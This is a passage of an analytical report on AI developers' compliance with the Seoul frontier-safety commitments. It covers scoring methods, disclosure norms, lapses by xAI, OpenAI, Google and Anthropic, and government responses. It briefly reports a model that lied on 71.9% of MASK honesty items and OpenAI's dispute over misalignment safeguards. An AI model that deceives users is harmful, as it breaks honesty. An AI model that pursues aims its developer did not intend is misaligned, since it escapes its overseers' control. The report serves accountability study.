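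Each reviewer also decides how much each indicator counts within a domain. One expert may consider outside testing the most important part of risk assessment, while another may care more about controlled trials of whether a model helps people do harm. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far the reviewers disagreed. SaferAI's fixed weights and published reasons are easier to check, but its subject is narrower, since written policies are easier to score with a checklist than conduct is. I would trust SaferAI more on what a company promised and the institute more on whether outsiders had tested a model.

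Neither method handles missing information well. On outside testing, the institute's evidence sheet has "no public mention" for Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and records that Z.ai commissioned none. All four received an F for risk assessment. For whistleblowing policies, the institute states that it gives zero points wherever it has no information. It concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice because it depends on public information.

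A developer's silence should count as failure on the safety framework and on the explanation that commitment VIII requires, but not on external red-teaming, which Samsung, for example, could have arranged in private.

The institute tries to reward openness by counting participation in its survey as a separate indicator. Yet in 2026 Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba did not, and both received a D for information sharing. A company that admits it has no outside testers should get more credit than one that does not answer, particularly under commitment VIII. Otherwise, companies without outside testers have little reason to answer.

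All four groups also have views of their own. The Midas Project is funded by donations and campaigns against companies that cut corners. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the 2026 results came out that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). SaferAI and METR both advised G42 on its framework. These views and ties don't invalidate the groups' findings, and the institute leaves the grading to outside experts, but they are a reason to prefer the underlying evidence to the letter grades.

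### Different habits of disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) failed Zhipu and DeepSeek but raised the question of whether the index was fair to Chinese companies. The index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are far less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture. China also already had rules for advanced AI, so its companies relied less on their own promises, while the United States and Britain had passed no law on frontier AI.

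The institute responded by briefing its reviewers on Chinese law. Each domain in the 2026 index comes with a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, from binding laws to drafts, so that reviewers can read a company's evidence in its legal setting. The panel also includes Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. For 2026 the staff added summaries of American state laws to the existing ones of the EU's Code of Practice, and told reviewers to treat all of them as context, not as scoring criteria.

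The briefing seems to have affected the grades. Neither Z.ai nor Mistral has a safety framework, but Z.ai received a D- in that domain and Mistral an F. The reviewers explained that Z.ai's grade largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment. The adjustment arguably now favours Chinese companies, since Chinese rules mostly address harmful content while the EU's AI Act addresses severe risks directly. But regulation cannot fully explain Z.ai's grade, because DeepSeek operates under the same rules and still received an F for its framework.

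The panel has less European representation. None of its six academics works in the EU, where Mistral, the lowest-ranked company, is based. There is little sign that this hurt Mistral. The institute credited it with signing the EU's Code of Practice, which supports the directory entry that was earlier the only evidence of its signature. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral's low grades came mostly from missing evidence, which it could have supplied by answering the survey.

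The cultural objection, that companies are being marked down by a foreign standard, has little force on the pledge itself, because Zhipu, TII and Samsung all agreed to a text that asked them to publish a framework by a set date. A Chinese company that never made that promise might fairly complain. Language is a better objection. An English-speaking group could easily miss a test that a company described only in a Korean or Chinese technical note, which is one more reason to read "no evidence found" as a statement about the public record.

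### American signatories that fell short

xAI is the closest American comparison, and it met the Paris deadline with only a draft. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (the Midas Project's newsletter), calls that draft largely a set of placeholders. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the company then missed its own date of 10 May for a final version. xAI published a fuller framework in August, six months after the Paris deadline.

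The final version contained a clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with such models, because they act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a rate of 49%, just under the limit.

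xAI published no safety report when it launched its flagship Grok 4 in July 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that the company had never joined the White House pledges on such reports, but had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses. In 2026 xAI skipped the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh.

xAI passes and Mistral fails on METR's list because only xAI has a framework. It's not obvious that xAI behaved better. Mistral broke the promise to publish a framework, while xAI published one late and then released a model that exceeded the limit it had just set. Staying within such limits was central to what the Seoul signatories agreed to. Outsiders could see that xAI had exceeded its limit only because it had published a number. Naver's framework has no capability thresholds, so nobody can catch Naver exceeding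 one. A scorecard that marks companies down for visible breaches but not for vague commitments would encourage them to be vague.

Leading American companies have also strained their own rules. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model in the "High" category for hacking. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework therefore called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure. Two outside critics found the wording clear. No independent body existed to settle the question before release.

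Google's case was less clear-cut. It updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026, and the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first pointed to its tests of the older model, then added that it had run further ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation. Gallagher suspects, based on the timing, that the updated mode was already running on the new model.

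The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, openly dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created enormous pressure to declare that a model lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text allows signatories to revise their approach if they explain why, but they also promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds. A pause that depends on rivals is hard to reconcile with that promise.

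These failures differ from those of most of the seven companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all let named outsiders test their flagship models, then loosened or stretched the rules for acting on the results. Zhipu, Mistral, Samsung and TII never published rules for severe risks. Both groups include companies with poor grades in the 2026 index, and Axios pointed out that the three failing companies came one each from the United States, China and Europe. But the American companies other than xAI are far ahead in arranging outside testing.

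### What governments did

The Seoul text made the Paris summit of February 2025 the deadline for frameworks but gave no role in reviewing them to the hosts of that summit or of later ones, including New Delhi in 2026. Britain, which announced the pledge with South Korea, has answered parliamentary questions by referring to discussions about frameworks and declining to comment on which models it can access, which gives no basis for judging any company's compliance.

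The International AI Safety Report 2026, guided by more than 100 experts from 30 countries, comes closer to an assessment with official weight. According to Gallagher's summary, twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain and outside checks on compliance are still limited. The report covers the industry as a whole and does not judge compliance company by company.

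Governments have done more by turning parts of the pledge into law. The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to give the AI Office a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. What counts as a violation is legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. New York's RAISE Act also requires frameworks. These laws could achieve what the Seoul deadline did not, at least for the companies they cover.

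They leave much of the content to the companies. Gallagher points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with the Californian law and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner document would probably find it compliant, because the document requires little. Gallagher therefore wants independent standards as well as independent auditors, and cites American accounting, where a private board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. In March 2026 the White House instead recommended overriding state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for frameworks or independent verification.

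On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All six had already signed the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia was not among the original signatories.

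The accord is legally unenforceable, like the Seoul text, but it goes further because its signatories have promised an outside auditor. In Seoul, companies promised only to explain what part outsiders play, if any, in checking whether they follow their own frameworks. An audit of internal controls would still be a compliance review, and the auditor might never run a model.

No company from outside the United States signed the accord, though the White House had set a precedent for inviting a foreign developer when it included Cohere in its second round of pledges in September 2023. Among the seven, the annual external review that G42 promised in February 2025 comes closest to the accord's auditor.
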